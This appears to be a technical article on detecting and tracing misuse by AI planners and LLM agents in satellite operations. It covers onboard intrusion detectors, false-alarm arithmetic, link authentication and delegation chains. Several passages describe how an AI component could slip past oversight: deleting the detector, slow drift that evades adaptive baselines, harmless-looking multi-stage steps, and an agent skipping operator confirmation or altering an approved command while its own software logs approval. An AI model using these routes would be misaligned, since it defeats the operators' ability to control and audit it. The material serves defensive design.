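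Engineers should check the published patterns before copying them. The indicator for a legitimate command with malicious parameters is meant to catch values above a safe threshold, but its printed pattern also requires the command to go to an unexpected subsystem. It would therefore miss an excessive torque command sent to the reaction wheels. Another indicator flags a rise in the command counter that no ground station action explains. On a satellite with an AI planner, every permitted request could trigger that alarm, so the rule would have to accept increments that match an entry in the enforcement point's log.

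The inventory is a good guide to which indicators matter. The table below pairs some of the planner's possible actions with indicators from the catalogue.

| What the planner might be able to do | Indicator | Data the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the on-board schedule | Unexpected modification of stored commands | Hash of the schedule and a record of each approved change |
| Change the clock | Unexpected time difference | A counter that no application can set |
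| Stop a protective program | Unexpected end of the fault-management process | A list of running programs from the operating system |
| Flood the audit log | High volume of log entries | Number of entries per component per minute |
| Contact a subsystem it has no business with | Unexpected communication between subsystems | Sender and receiver of each message |

### SpaceCOP

The Aerospace Corporation released SpaceCOP, an on-board intrusion detector, in August 2026. The open-source version is a cFS application that uses the catalogue's indicators. According to Bailey and Tinney, it runs several monitors in parallel:

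- The message monitor connects to the software bus. It looks for unknown message types, floods of messages, suspicious parameters, changes in the state of sensors and inconsistent packet times.
- The system-call monitor watches the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It relies on a small module inside the Linux kernel.
- The file monitor compares the contents and hashes of files in critical directories and raises an alert if someone adds, changes or deletes one.
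- Other monitors check memory, storage and processor use against thresholds and report new processes.

A mission could put the planner's learned weights and settings in one of the critical directories. SpaceCOP would then raise an alert if someone replaced the model, even if the new version behaved normally at first. The process monitor would detect the planner starting another program, but not making bad decisions within its own process. The message monitor is the most useful for detecting those decisions.

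The open-source version of the detector is an ordinary cFS application, so a misbehaving component could probably delete it. A closed-source version runs in a separate environment, which its developers say makes it more independent. A mission that uses the open-source version should have another program regularly confirm that the detector is still running, and should isolate the planner from both programs.

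Bailey and Tinney say that SpaceCOP does not overwhelm the computer's resources, but their slides give no detection or false-alarm rates. SpaceCOP stores its alerts on board in STIX format until the ground requests them. Its developers have not yet decided which supporting evidence to attach, and automatic blocking is a later goal.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

The first release of SpaceCOP also includes early versions of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. Its encoder turns a message of $k$ numbers, $x$, into a shorter code, and its decoder turns the code into a rebuilt message, $\hat{x}$. Engineers train it on normal messages, so it learns the regularities in them. When a message breaks these regularities, the rebuilt version tends to be poor. The detector measures the average squared difference and compares it with a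 threshold $\tau$:

$$e = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(x_j-\hat{x}_j\right)^2, \qquad \text{alarm if } e > \tau$$

A toy autoencoder for a reaction wheel takes messages of three scaled numbers: the commanded torque, the change in wheel speed and the motor current. In normal operation, these rise and fall together, so one number is enough for the code. The encoder averages the three numbers, and the decoder repeats the average three times. The threshold is 0.05.

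| Message | Values | Rebuilt values | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal turn | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.007 | No |
| Wheel slows down when it should speed up | 1.0, −1.0, 1.0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.889 | Yes |
| Torque far too high | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0 | No |

When the wheel slows down, each value is within its usual range but the combination is wrong, so separate limits on torque, speed and current would not detect the problem. The change in speed accounts for two thirds of the error, so operators know to check it first. Bailey and Tinney want to use SpaceCOP's autoencoders to explain alarms in this way.

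The excessive torque goes undetected because it follows the normal pattern on a larger scale. A real network is more complicated and might rebuild such a message badly, and so reveal it, but engineers can't rely on that. A fixed torque limit would catch the excessive torque at once.

To choose the threshold, engineers can run the autoencoder on normal messages left out of training and set $\tau$ at the 99.99th percentile of the errors. About one normal message in 10,000 will still have an error above $\tau$, provided that normal messages in orbit resemble those in the sample. SpaceCOP has one autoencoder for each type of command or telemetry, which its developers say makes the models simpler and more accurate. The developers train the models in the laboratory on a script of normal behaviour. If the script leaves out a legitimate but rare event, such as a manoeuvre to avoid debris, the detector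 may raise an alarm the first time it happens.

### Checking the order of messages

SwRI built a simpler detector in a four-month project in 2024. It logs the messages on the software bus and builds a graph of the cycles that valid messages follow. On the example satellite, one cycle could be a pointing request, a wheel command, a report that the satellite is steady, an image capture and then another pointing request.

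The detector stores the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each message type. A cell contains 1 if the column's message may follow the row's message, and 0 otherwise. When a thruster command arrives straight after an image capture, the detector looks up one cell, finds a 0 and raises an alarm. The lookup takes the same time however large the table is, which suits slow flight processors. A second table in non-volatile memory lists the response to each kind of anomaly, and operators' feedback updates it.

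SwRI sent streams of valid and anomalous messages through a simulated satellite based on a real mission. The detector identified every anomaly in every run. The published summary gives no number of anomalies, however, and without one a score of 100% is hard to interpret. If the true detection rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent anomalies, the chance of catching them all is $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

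$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n} \approx 1-\frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect score on 30 anomalies shows that the detector catches at least about 90% of such anomalies. A claim of 99% requires a perfect score on 300. Both results apply only to misuse that resembles the test anomalies. SwRI's summary also omits how often the detector flagged valid messages.

SwRI acknowledges that the detector depends on the accuracy of its initial data and can't rank anomalies by how critical they are. The first limit is serious for an AI component. If engineers record the example satellite while its bus is open, and the planner fires a thruster during the recording, the graph will include the firing in a valid cycle. A table of message types also omits parameters, so the detector can't distinguish a tilt of 48 degrees from one of 12.

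A learned model can consider more of the recent history. Cohen (2022), in *Space Vehicle Onboard Cyber Defense using AI/ML*, describes an earlier Aerospace Corporation design with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The network learns normal command sequences, and the detector raises an alarm on unusual ones. Cohen's example network has a window of ten commands. This longer window could reveal an unusual sequence even when each pair of neighbouring commands is normal, but the network needs more computing than a table lookup, and its decisions are harder to explain.

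### Results from simulated attacks

*LighTellite*, by Ben Siman Tov, Grolman and colleagues, contains some of the most detailed published numbers. They simulated 58 complete orbits on a CubeSat test bed with a Raspberry Pi computer. Nothing was wrong in 23 of the orbits. In the other 35, they overloaded the computer, secretly transmitted stored images by radio, or did both.

The detectors were variational autoencoders, which encode each message as a range of likely values rather than one fixed value. Some models read power-system data, such as voltages, currents and battery temperature, and others read computer data, such as processor use and network traffic. The larger power-system model caught 91% of the overloads but only 7% of the image leaks, while the larger computer-data model caught 99% of the leaks. A mission that monitors only traditional health telemetry could therefore miss almost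 all of this kind of data theft.

LighTellite switches between the models during the orbit. One learned agent sets an energy budget, and another chooses a small or a large model for each stretch of data. When the test included both attacks, the researchers report a detection rate of 90.1% in one chart and 88.5% in another, compared with 81.3% and 79.1% for the best single model.

The improvement came with more false alarms. LighTellite wrongly flagged 13.4% of the harmless windows, while the models that used only computer data flagged about 4%. Each window covers 60 samples, or roughly a minute. Even if the windows didn't overlap, LighTellite's rate would mean about 11 false alarms per orbit.

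The energy saving seems a weak reason to accept them. LighTellite used 55 millijoules per orbit, compared with about 71 for the larger models. A CubeSat with an average power of one watt has about 5,400 joules available in a 90-minute orbit. The real consumption may be higher than published, because the totals equal only eight runs of a model per orbit and the design divides the orbit into 64 pieces, but it would still be a tiny part of the available energy.

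*Integrated Cyberattack Detection for Satellites* (Jauernig, 2026) describes an autoencoder-based detector with only 8,465 adjustable parameters. It wrongly flagged 2.82% of harmless traffic. On a prototype, it took 4 to 240 milliseconds to analyse each window of data, depending on the stage. The design adds fixed rules and log analysis to catch what the autoencoder misses.

For attack detection, Jauernig reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real. The scores range from about 83% for partly corrupted frames to 93% for attacks that replaced a message's whole payload. The same detector would score lower in orbit, where misuse is much rarer than in the test, because a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

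### Silent Shield in orbit

The consultancy Deloitte has tested a detector called Silent Shield on its own satellite, Deloitte-1, launched in March 2025. Via Satellite (2025) reports that a one-way diode lets Silent Shield receive data from across the satellite without adding risk. The hardware version has its own computing, storage and communications. *Deloitte demonstrates technologies to protect satellites from cyber attacks* (National Space Facilities Control and Test Center) explains that an intruder who took over the detector could not use it to attack the rest of the satellite.

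This separation should also make it hard for a misbehaving component to switch off the detector. However, the one-way connection prevents the detector from requesting more data from the flight computer or stopping a command, so another system has to act on its alarms.

Deloitte's engineers ran simulated attacks against the orbiting satellite. Space Daily reports that Silent Shield flagged the threats "promptly and accurately", but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of trials. The flight shows that such a detector can operate in orbit, but without those figures it can't be compared with LighTellite, whose published errors come from simulations. Deloitte (2026) announced plans in April for a software-only version for satellites already in service. Buyers should ask what will replace the diode on satellites built without one.

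### Why most alarms are false

Suppose ten of the records the example satellite writes each second are internal commands, which makes 864,000 commands a day. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless command in 10,000, it produces about 86 false alarms a day. An operator who spends two minutes on each would need nearly three hours a day to review them.

Real misuse is much rarer. Let $N$ be the number of commands in a month, $m$ the number that are misuse, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

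$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,m}{d\,m + f\,(N-m)}$$

With 30 days of commands, one real misuse and a detection rate of 95%, this gives

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.0001 \times 25{,}919{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}700}$$

An operator would have to examine about 2,700 alarms to find one real case. Catching more misuse would barely help, because even a detector that caught every case would raise about 2,600 alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 27 million harmless commands. By the same rule of three that applies to SwRI's test, proving that rate would take about 82 million harmless commands without a false alarm, or 95 days of the satellite's traffic.

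Applying the detector to fewer commands works better. If the satellite handles 12 thruster commands a day and the detector examines only those, with the same error rates, it will raise a false alarm about once every two years. If the monthly misuse involves the thrusters, 96% of the alarms will be real. Wheel and heater commands can go to a check that uses less computing power, and the satellite can store the results for later analysis without alerting anyone.

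### When combined signals help

Another way to cut false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same command. Suppose each has a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 and catches 95% of misuse. If their errors are independent, both will flag only one in 100 million harmless commands, which is about one false alarm every four months on the example satellite. The pair catches 90% of misuse, because a miss by either detector prevents the alarm.

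Independence is a strong assumption, because a single cause, such as a wrong clock or a sudden change of mode, can set off both detectors. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the second detector tends to repeat the first one's false alarms, assuming their misses remain independent.

| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | False alarms per month | Share of alarms that are real |
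|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 0.26 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 26 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 in 10 | 259 | 1 in 290 |

Two programs that read the same software bus are likely to share errors, and an intruder who can forge bus messages may deceive both at once. For a thruster firing, the satellite could combine the command record with the valve's electrical current and the motion that the gyroscopes measure. A software fault that corrupts the command record is unlikely to also open a valve or turn the satellite. Bailey and Tinney likewise recommend checking abnormal telemetry against a model of the spacecraft's physics.

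Feeding all the data into one model isn't enough. In tests by Ben Siman Tov and colleagues, models that read both power and computer data performed worse on each single attack than the best specialised model.

A mission could instead raise an alarm when either detector does. If the detectors' errors were independent, this would catch 99.75% of misuse but raise about 173 false alarms a day. This makes sense only for a few commands where a miss would do serious harm.

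### The same symptom from a fault or from misuse

Even a correct alarm shows only that something unusual happened. In the table below, the causes of the first five symptoms come from Bailey and Tinney. The last row and the right-hand column are additions for the example satellite.

| Symptom | Fault or harmless cause | Misuse | Evidence that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected jump in time | Oscillator drift, navigation fault or bad time update | False time signal or deliberate clock change | Protected counter and the log of clock corrections |
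| Abnormal sensor value | Radiation, failed sensor or calibration error | Manipulated sensor data or stored values | A separate sensor and the hash of the calibration table |
| New process or system call | Restart, software defect or maintenance | Rogue application, malware or abuse of privileges | Upload records and the hash of the program |
| High processor or memory use | Fault recovery, endless loop or heavier workload | Deliberate exhaustion of resources | Use per process and the planner's recent inputs |
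| Lost or late packets | Radio conditions, handover or congestion | Jamming, flooding or protocol manipulation | Signal strength and traffic per sender |
| Unplanned thruster firing | Faulty valve or urgent wheel management | Command from a component without authority | Driver's command record, valve current and wheel speeds |

Unusual activity can have additional harmless causes when the spacecraft uses an AI planner. For example, the planner may use more processor time because clouds have covered half its targets and it has to search for a new plan. The inputs in its AI record would show whether the planning problem had become harder.

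Learned detectors don't by themselves resolve the ambiguity between faults and attacks. Davis and colleagues propose a model that measures how closely a satellite's current state matches its normal one, and they expect both faults and attacks to lower the score. They also note a lack of realistic data from on-board networks, which makes it hard to train a model to distinguish the two. An alert should therefore describe what happened, such as "thruster fired outside its window", and leave the cause open, because "intrusion detected" may mislead operators.

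Davis and colleagues are particularly concerned about multi-stage attacks in which each step looks harmless. On the example satellite, the planner might save an unusual note, then change the clock by two seconds, then add an ordinary-looking entry to the schedule. A detector that evaluates each event separately could pass all three. Linking events from the same requester over several hours gives a better chance of detecting the attack, but requires more memory.

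### When normal behaviour changes

Suppose an updated planner divides the day differently and sends a pointing request every 6 minutes instead of every 48. Every request is permitted, but a detector trained on the old version may flag most of them. The same can happen without an update. A large wildfire could lead the planner to photograph one region repeatedly, a pattern that never appeared in training.

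Bailey and Tinney advise against fixed thresholds and recommend baselines that adapt over the life of the mission. Adaptation reduces false alarms, but a slow change can slip past it. Let $x(t)$ be the number of pointing requests on day $t$, and let the baseline $b(t)$ move a tenth of the way towards the latest count each day:

$$b(t+1) = 0.9\,b(t) + 0.1\,x(t), \qquad \text{alarm if } x(t) > 1.5\,b(t)$$

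A sudden rise from 30 requests a day to 48 triggers an alarm on the first day. If the number instead grows by 4% a day, the ratio $x/b$ of daily requests to the baseline climbs towards $1 + 0.04/0.1 = 1.4$ and never reaches the alarm threshold of 1.5. After 30 days, the planner sends 97 requests a day, more than three times the original number, without having triggered an alarm.

Engineers can prevent this by keeping the original baseline and comparing the current one with it every week. They should also keep some fixed limits, because repetition should never make a thruster command from the planner acceptable.

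Before a planned update, the mission can prepare a new baseline. Engineers run the new planner on the ground with inputs recorded in orbit, retrain the detector on its output and link the new baseline to the hash of the new model. If the hash on board changes without a matching baseline, that alone is reason for an alarm. A network as small as Jauernig's needs about 34 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter, which a 9.6-kilobit-per-second uplink can carry in under half a minute. A separate network of that size for each of 100 message types would need 3.4 megabytes, which would take almost five days to send at ten minutes of contact a day.

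The ground runs are necessary because a planner produces so little data in orbit. At 30 requests a day, collecting 10,000 examples would take 11 months, and that is barely enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Recorded inputs may not include emergencies such as a new wildfire or a failed wheel, so engineers should add simulated ones to the runs. During the first weeks after an update, the satellite can send every AI record to the ground and limit the planner to a narrower set of pointing angles, so the detector's early mistakes matter less.

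## Tracing access between spacecraft and the ground

An on-board detector can establish that a command came from the planner, but the planner may have acted on a request from somewhere else. Howell's *Yes, it runs 'Doom'* (2026) reports what appears to be the first voice command to a satellite. In July 2026, amateur radio operators in Oslo transmitted the spoken words "PRETTY PLAY DOOM" to OPS-SAT PRETTY, an experimental ESA satellite. According to Rabie's *An Amateur Radio Operator Told a Satellite to Play 'Doom'*, an on-board speech-to-text model transcribed the words, and the satellite launched the video game by itself. Operators normally build a digital telecommand, but this request arrived as sound. If the log recorded only the program that started the game, an investigator couldn't tell that the request came from a person speaking on the ground.

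The table shows other places where a request to the example satellite could begin.

| Where the request begins | How it reaches the satellite | Sender that the satellite sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent in mission control | Ground software turns the agent's request into a telecommand | Mission control |
| Relay satellite | The relay creates a command, or alters one that it should only forward | The relay or mission control, depending on the link's security |
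| Hosted payload (a customer's instrument on board) | The customer commands the payload, which then asks the satellite to turn | The payload |
| Neighbouring spacecraft | The neighbour's planner asks for an observation | The neighbour |

A request can also take effect long after it was made. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) describes a ground-based agent that turns operators' plain-language goals into control policies for a satellite network. The agent tests each policy in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the network, and the satellites then run the compact policies that passed. By the time a satellite acts on a policy, the agent may be working on another task. The satellite's log should therefore contain the policy's hash, and a record on the ground should link this hash to the agent's request. The simulation tests how a policy behaves, but not whether the agent had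 permission to change it.

An engineer can find the possible routes by drawing a graph with a node for each module and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ if $u$ issues commands to $v$. Ear, Chang and Xu (2026) call this graph a mission control flow in *SCRM*. Every path that ends at the thruster driver needs a check along it. Encrypting the links between modules isn't enough because, as Ear and colleagues point out, a compromised module can send harmful commands over a properly authenticated channel.

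### The German Aerospace Center's agent

Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, connected language-model agents to a simulated satellite at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). NOS3 simulated the satellite, which ran cFS as its flight software. On the ground, the mission control program YAMCS received telemetry and sent commands. The language models ran on local computers, so the system didn't depend on a cloud service.

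One agent read selected telemetry values and compared them with fixed rules, and another wrote status summaries. A third, the procedure agent, could diagnose faults and send commands. It had four main tools:

- search a collection of procedures, command definitions and system descriptions
- read the latest telemetry
- ask the operator to confirm a command
- send a command through YAMCS's web interface

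In the demonstration, an operator mimicked a damaged solar panel by reducing its output in the simulator, and the battery voltage fell to 23.5 volts, below the alarm threshold of 24. When the operator asked for a diagnosis, the procedure agent found that the solar array's voltage was also low even though the satellite was in sunlight. It retrieved the relevant procedure and recommended switching off a non-essential load. The operator asked for the command, read the agent's proposal and clicked "Confirm". The agent sent the command, and telemetry then showed that the switch was off and the battery was draining more slowly.

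This shows that the parts can work together, but it is a single scenario in which the operator prompted both the diagnosis and the repair. Campanelli and Hiebl leave success rates, diagnostic accuracy and response times to future work. The published account of the agent's reasoning also gives the "recently simulated panel degradation" as the cause, which the telemetry alone wouldn't have revealed. The account may be an edited version of what the model wrote.

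The operator's confirmation is the main safeguard, but it depends on the agent following its instructions to call the confirmation tool before calling a separate tool to send the command. Campanelli and Hiebl describe no check in YAMCS that an operator approved that particular command. If the model skipped the confirmation, or got approval to turn off switch 3 and then sent a command to turn off switch 5, the command might still reach the satellite. The log might not show this, because the agent's own software writes the entry "Operator confirmed".

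The sending tool offers some protection because it looks up each command in a configuration file. A command missing from the file should fail, provided that the agent can't edit the file or contact YAMCS another way. But the file only lists commands that exist, including ones an operator has just rejected.

### Checking authority on the ground

A better arrangement would separate proposing actions from approving them. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends three stages: the language model proposes a sequence of actions, conventional programs check that it is physically feasible, and flight software or a ground operator authorises it. Engineers decide in advance what kind of authorisation each command needs, so the model can't classify its own request as harmless.

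In DLR's system, the last check could sit in a gateway in front of YAMCS. When the operator clicks "Confirm", a separate approval service would compute a code

$$c = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{satellite}\,\|\,\text{command}\,\|\,\text{parameters}\,\|\,\text{expiry}\,\|\,n)$$

where $K$ is a secret key that only the approval service and the gateway hold, and $n$ is a number that the gateway accepts once. The agent can deliver the code but can't produce one. If it changes switch 3 to switch 5, the gateway's calculation no longer matches, and the command goes nowhere. For this to work, the agent must have no password for YAMCS itself. The approval page should also display the actual command as well as the agent's explanation of it.

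*PHOENIX* (2026) proposes a ground team of six AI agents. A safety agent must validate each command, and a supervisor agent must approve it, before it reaches the satellite. This is quicker than waiting for a person. However, all six agents are versions of the same language model with different additional training, and they work from the same compact health report, so the safety agent and the supervisor may make the same mistake.

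The satellite's own enforcement point should still check what arrives, because an intruder who controls the gateway can approve anything.

### What a secure radio link proves

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on communication standards, has a protocol for protecting the link between mission control and a spacecraft, and its *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains the reasoning behind it. Data travels over the link in units called frames. When authentication is on, the two ends share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a message authentication code from the data and a counter that rises with each protected frame. The spacecraft repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the codes don't match or the counter is too low.

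A frame that passes the protocol's checks came from a sender with the key and was not altered in transit or replayed. This is strong evidence that it did not come from an outsider with a transmitter. But if mission control used this protocol to send commands from DLR's agent, those commands would carry valid codes, just as a human operator's would. CCSDS lists access control among the services it chose not to include in the protocol.

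It also left out non-repudiation, which is proof of origin that a sender can't later deny. Both ends hold the same key, so either could have produced a given code. An outside investigator with a copy of a valid frame therefore can't prove from the code alone that mission control created the frame.

A mission can still use the protocol to separate an AI agent's commands from those of human operators. The protocol allows up to 65,536 security associations on a physical channel, each with its own settings and keys. Mission control could reserve one for the agent, and the satellite could apply rules set for the agent to everything that arrives through it. The ground gateway would have to keep the agent from accessing the operators' keys. Even then, the satellite could identify which security association a command used, but not which version of the model was running.

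A security check can also fail without an attack. The radio link carries two kinds of command frame. The ground retransmits one kind after an error, while the other bypasses this mechanism. Suppose a transmission error spoils frame 20, and the satellite then accepts bypass frame 21. When the ground sends frame 20 again, the satellite rejects it because the frame's counter is lower than frame 21's, and reports a security failure. CCSDS advises against mixing the two kinds on one protected channel while a retransmission is still possible.

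Links between satellites raise a further problem with keys. If every pair in a constellation of 100 has its own key, the operator has to manage

$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

keys. A single shared key is much simpler, but then any satellite can impersonate any other. For large constellations, CCSDS suggests considering security at a higher layer, such as the network or the application.

### Store-and-forward networks

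Some space networks have no continuous path from sender to receiver. In the Bundle Protocol, a node stores a message, called a bundle, until it can pass the bundle on, which may take days. In *RFC 9172*, Birrane and McKeever define Bundle Protocol Security (BPSec) for such networks. A node can attach an integrity block, which reveals changes to part of the bundle, or a confidentiality block, which encrypts part of it. This protection can last from source to destination, including while a relay stores the bundle.

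BPSec identifies the source as a node in the network. If a planner and a camera program share a node, the integrity block alone doesn't show which of them made a request. BPSec also doesn't address malicious software that runs on the same computer and steals the keys.

Birrane and McKeever warn that a valid integrity block shows only that a holder of the relevant key made it. Suppose mission control sends a bundle to the example satellite through a relay that has its own legitimate key. The relay can remove mission control's block, change the message and add its own block. If the satellite accepts any legitimate key, it will accept the changed message as one from the relay. The relay can also remove the block without replacing it, which leaves no trace in the bundle. To catch both cases, the satellite must require commands to have an integrity block made with mission control's key.

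Nodes can report security problems with standard reason codes, such as "missing" when a required block is absent and "failed" when a check doesn't succeed. These reports would be useful in an audit log, but an attacker who intercepts them learns which attempts nearly succeeded. Birrane and McKeever suggest encrypting them as one safeguard.

### Carrying the requester's identity through every hop

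Relays and neighbouring spacecraft often need to do more than forward data. In *Standards and Schematics for Intelligent Extensible Mission Architectures in Space*, Gizzi, Gibson and colleagues propose a simple message format for cooperation between spacecraft. In their example, a satellite that detects a possible wildfire cloud but can't reach the ground requests that a neighbour with a thermal camera observe the site and send the data down. The request contains two actions, a location and a time limit of 20 seconds. It has no field for the requester's identity and no proof of permission. Missions can extend this minimal format, and those that let satellites command one another should add both.

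Suppose the example satellite, A, accepts thruster requests from satellite B because B runs the constellation's collision-avoidance program. An imaging agent in mission control is allowed to ask B for pictures but not to move any satellite. The agent sends B the message "ask A to move aside". If B writes a new request in its own name, A will fire its thrusters because B is a permitted sender. The agent has then used B's authority to move A, the same confused deputy problem that can occur inside one spacecraft.

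The remedy is to keep the original request attached:

1. The software around the agent writes a request with the agent's identity, the model's hash, the exact action, the target satellite, an expiry time and a unique number. It signs the request with a private key that the model can't read.
2. Each node that handles the request adds a signed record of whom it came from and whom it goes to next.
3. If a node turns the request into a different one, it attaches the original and signs the new version.
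4. Satellite A checks all the signatures, then checks the action against the permissions of the original requester and of every node that changed the request.

If $P_0$ is the set of actions that the original requester may cause on A, and $P_1$ to $P_k$ are the corresponding sets for the nodes that changed the request, then A should allow an action only if it belongs to

$$P_0 \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_k$$

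B's set includes thruster firings, but the agent's doesn't, so A refuses. This formula should leave out relays that only forward a sealed request, because including them would require the mission to give thruster rights to every relay along the route. These relays need only permission to forward.

Digital signatures are better than shared keys for tracing access because any node can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026) proposes adding signatures and authorisation rules to commands at the application level, but it is not an adopted standard. These could travel inside frames that the CCSDS protocol already protects.

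BPSec allows only one standard integrity block for each part of a bundle, so a relay can't sign the requester's message a second time, but it can put its own record in a new part of the bundle and sign that. Auditors can also use these records to detect a missing hop. If the agent's record lists B as the next node and the only other record comes from a relay called C, somebody has removed B's record.

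The records are small and quick to send. With a common 64-byte signature and about 36 bytes for names and times, each record takes about 100 bytes, so three take a quarter of a second to send on a 9.6-kilobit-per-second link. Withdrawing a permission is harder, because a satellite that is out of contact won't receive the withdrawal. Short expiry times limit the damage, but permissions that expire too soon will block legitimate requests that have spent hours in a relay's memory.

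### Monitoring maturity levels

Including an identity in the traffic is useful only if somebody examines that traffic. Bailey and Tinney, of the Aerospace Corporation, use a scale from 0 to 3 to grade how well a mission monitors for intrusions, and they urge operators to aim higher than level 1. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the example satellite.

| Level | What the mission monitors | What it would miss |
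|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: no network sensors and no monitoring of individual computers | Everything, until someone notices the effects |
| 1 | Ordinary office-type traffic leaving the ground network; some computers send their logs to a central system | A harmful command that an agent sends through the normal mission control software |
| 2 | Ordinary traffic, logs from all ground computers, and commands on their way to the spacecraft | Commands that begin on board or on a neighbouring satellite, and false telemetry |
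| 3 | Commands, downlinked telemetry and activity on board, with an intrusion detector on the spacecraft | Misuse that resembles normal work, and the true origin of a request if a relay has replaced the requester's name |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for an agent like DLR's, because level 2 adds a sensor that reads the commands themselves. That sensor could flag a thruster command outside its window, but it couldn't distinguish an operator's command from the agent's unless the ground software labelled them differently.

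A level 2 system may not monitor a hosted payload at all. CCSDS notes that some telecommunications payloads have a separate link for their own control, so a customer's commands may not pass through the operator's sensors. At level 3, the satellite can at least detect what the payload does next. No level covers a partner's satellite. If B has no detector and keeps poor logs, an investigator may trace a request from A back to B but no further.

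### Putting three logs in order

When a request crosses several machines, investigators have to combine logs timestamped by different clocks. Suppose satellites A and B and a ground station each keep a log, and any two of their clocks differ by at most 2 seconds. In the invented events below, the letter in each label identifies the log, and the digit is the event's sequence number in that log.

| Event | Local time | Record |
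|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10:00:03.1 | A's planner sends image request 7712 to B |
| A2 | 10:00:04.0 | A's enforcement point refuses a thruster request from the planner |
| B1 | 10:00:02.2 | B receives request 7712 |
| B2 | 10:00:03.0 | B fires a thruster |
| B3 | 10:00:05.9 | B receives order 88, which bans thruster firings |
| G1 | 10:00:04.6 | The ground station sends order 88 to B |

Sorting by local time would put B1 first, so B would appear to have received the request before A sent it. Other evidence gives a more reliable order:

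- Sequence numbers show that A1 came before A2, and that B1, B2 and B3 happened in that order.
- A message leaves before it arrives, so A1 came before B1, and G1 came before B3.
- If two local times are more than 2 seconds apart, the earlier time belongs to the earlier event. B1 and G1 are 2.4 seconds apart, so B1 came first. It follows that A1 also came before G1, although their times are only 1.5 seconds apart.

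The messages also reveal something about the clocks. B recorded the arrival of request 7712 at a time 0.9 seconds earlier than A recorded sending it. B's clock must therefore be between 0.9 and 2 seconds behind A's:

$$0.9 < \text{clock}_A - \text{clock}_B \le 2$$

This also settles the order of A2 and B3, which are 1.9 seconds apart and so too close for the 2-second rule. B3 happened at 10:00:06.8 or later by A's clock, well after A2.

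Six events make 15 pairs, and the investigator now knows the order of 11. The other four remain unknown:

| Pair | Open question |
|---|---|
| A2 and B1 | Did A refuse the thruster request before B received the image request? |
| A2 and B2 | Did A refuse it before B fired? |
| A2 and G1 | Did A refuse it before the ground sent the ban? |
| B2 and G1 | Did B fire before the ground sent the ban? |

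An accurate timeline leaves these pairs unordered. For some of them, the order doesn't matter. B received the ban only after it fired, so it didn't disobey an order it had, whether or not the ground had already sent the ban. Likewise, A's planner contacted B before A refused the planner's thruster request, so that refusal wasn't the reason for the contact.

The order of events shows that B fired a thruster after request 7712, but not that the request caused the firing. B may have turned towards the target and used a thruster to slow its wheels, or it may have fired for an unrelated reason. If B's thruster record contains the number 7712, it links the firing directly to the request.

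Investigators should trust the CCSDS protocol's anti-replay counter over its ordinary frame sequence count. The anti-replay counter is part of the authenticated data, but the retransmission mechanism sets the frame sequence count after the security step, so an attacker could change that count without invalidating the authentication code. Changing a clock could also break the 2-second assumption, but the order of messages would still hold.

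### Sharing alerts between operators

Satellites A and B may belong to different companies, in which case neither company can reconstruct the events alone. They need a common format for alerts, such as STIX, which SpaceCOP already uses for alerts that include times and geographical locations. But Bailey and Tinney call the current standard lacking. STIX has standard objects for files, network addresses and running programs, but none for a thruster firing or a spacecraft's mode. Operators can add their own fields, but these help only if the recipient's software can process them.

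Detection rules don't transfer easily between missions, since each mission has its own names for commands and telemetry. For one mission, the Aerospace Corporation built a tool that matched all of SPARTA's indicators to the telemetry the spacecraft already produced. Bailey and Tinney recommend reusable software that translates each mission's data into a common form, so a rule written for one satellite can run on another.

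Operators may also be reluctant to share information. Abbasi and colleagues include a talk by Markus Rückert of ESA, who warned that dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, can limit what the parties tell each other. He also said that missions share ground infrastructure to save money, which gives attackers more ways in. Operators therefore have a good reason to share at least some information, because a compromised ground station could affect every customer that uses it.

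A useful alert about the firing on B could be short, giving the behaviour ("thruster fired after a request from another operator's satellite"), the time with its 2-second uncertainty, the request number, the apparent requester and the route. B's operator could withhold the firing's duration and direction, since these might reveal what the satellite can do. It could also include a hash of the full record in case the two companies later agree to compare evidence. B's operator should also sign the alert, because a forged alert could persuade A's operator to shut down a healthy planner. A's operator can use the request number to find A1 in its own log and see the refused thruster request that came 0.9 seconds later.

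## Containing a suspected component without losing the evidence

Operators who receive an alert during a pass can decide whether to shut the planner down. At 03:12 nobody is in contact with the satellite, and the next pass begins at 04:45. For those 93 minutes, the satellite has to follow rules that people wrote in advance.

Suppose the thruster command got through this time. Seconds later, the detector reports a two-second firing outside every approved window, and the thruster driver's record lists the planner as the requester. The planner may have bypassed the enforcement point, or the record may be wrong and a valve faulty.

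### Six responses

Shutting down a suspect program at once could disable a function the satellite needs. Jero and colleagues also reject the other common response, logging the event and carrying on, because irreversible damage may occur before an operator reads the log entry.

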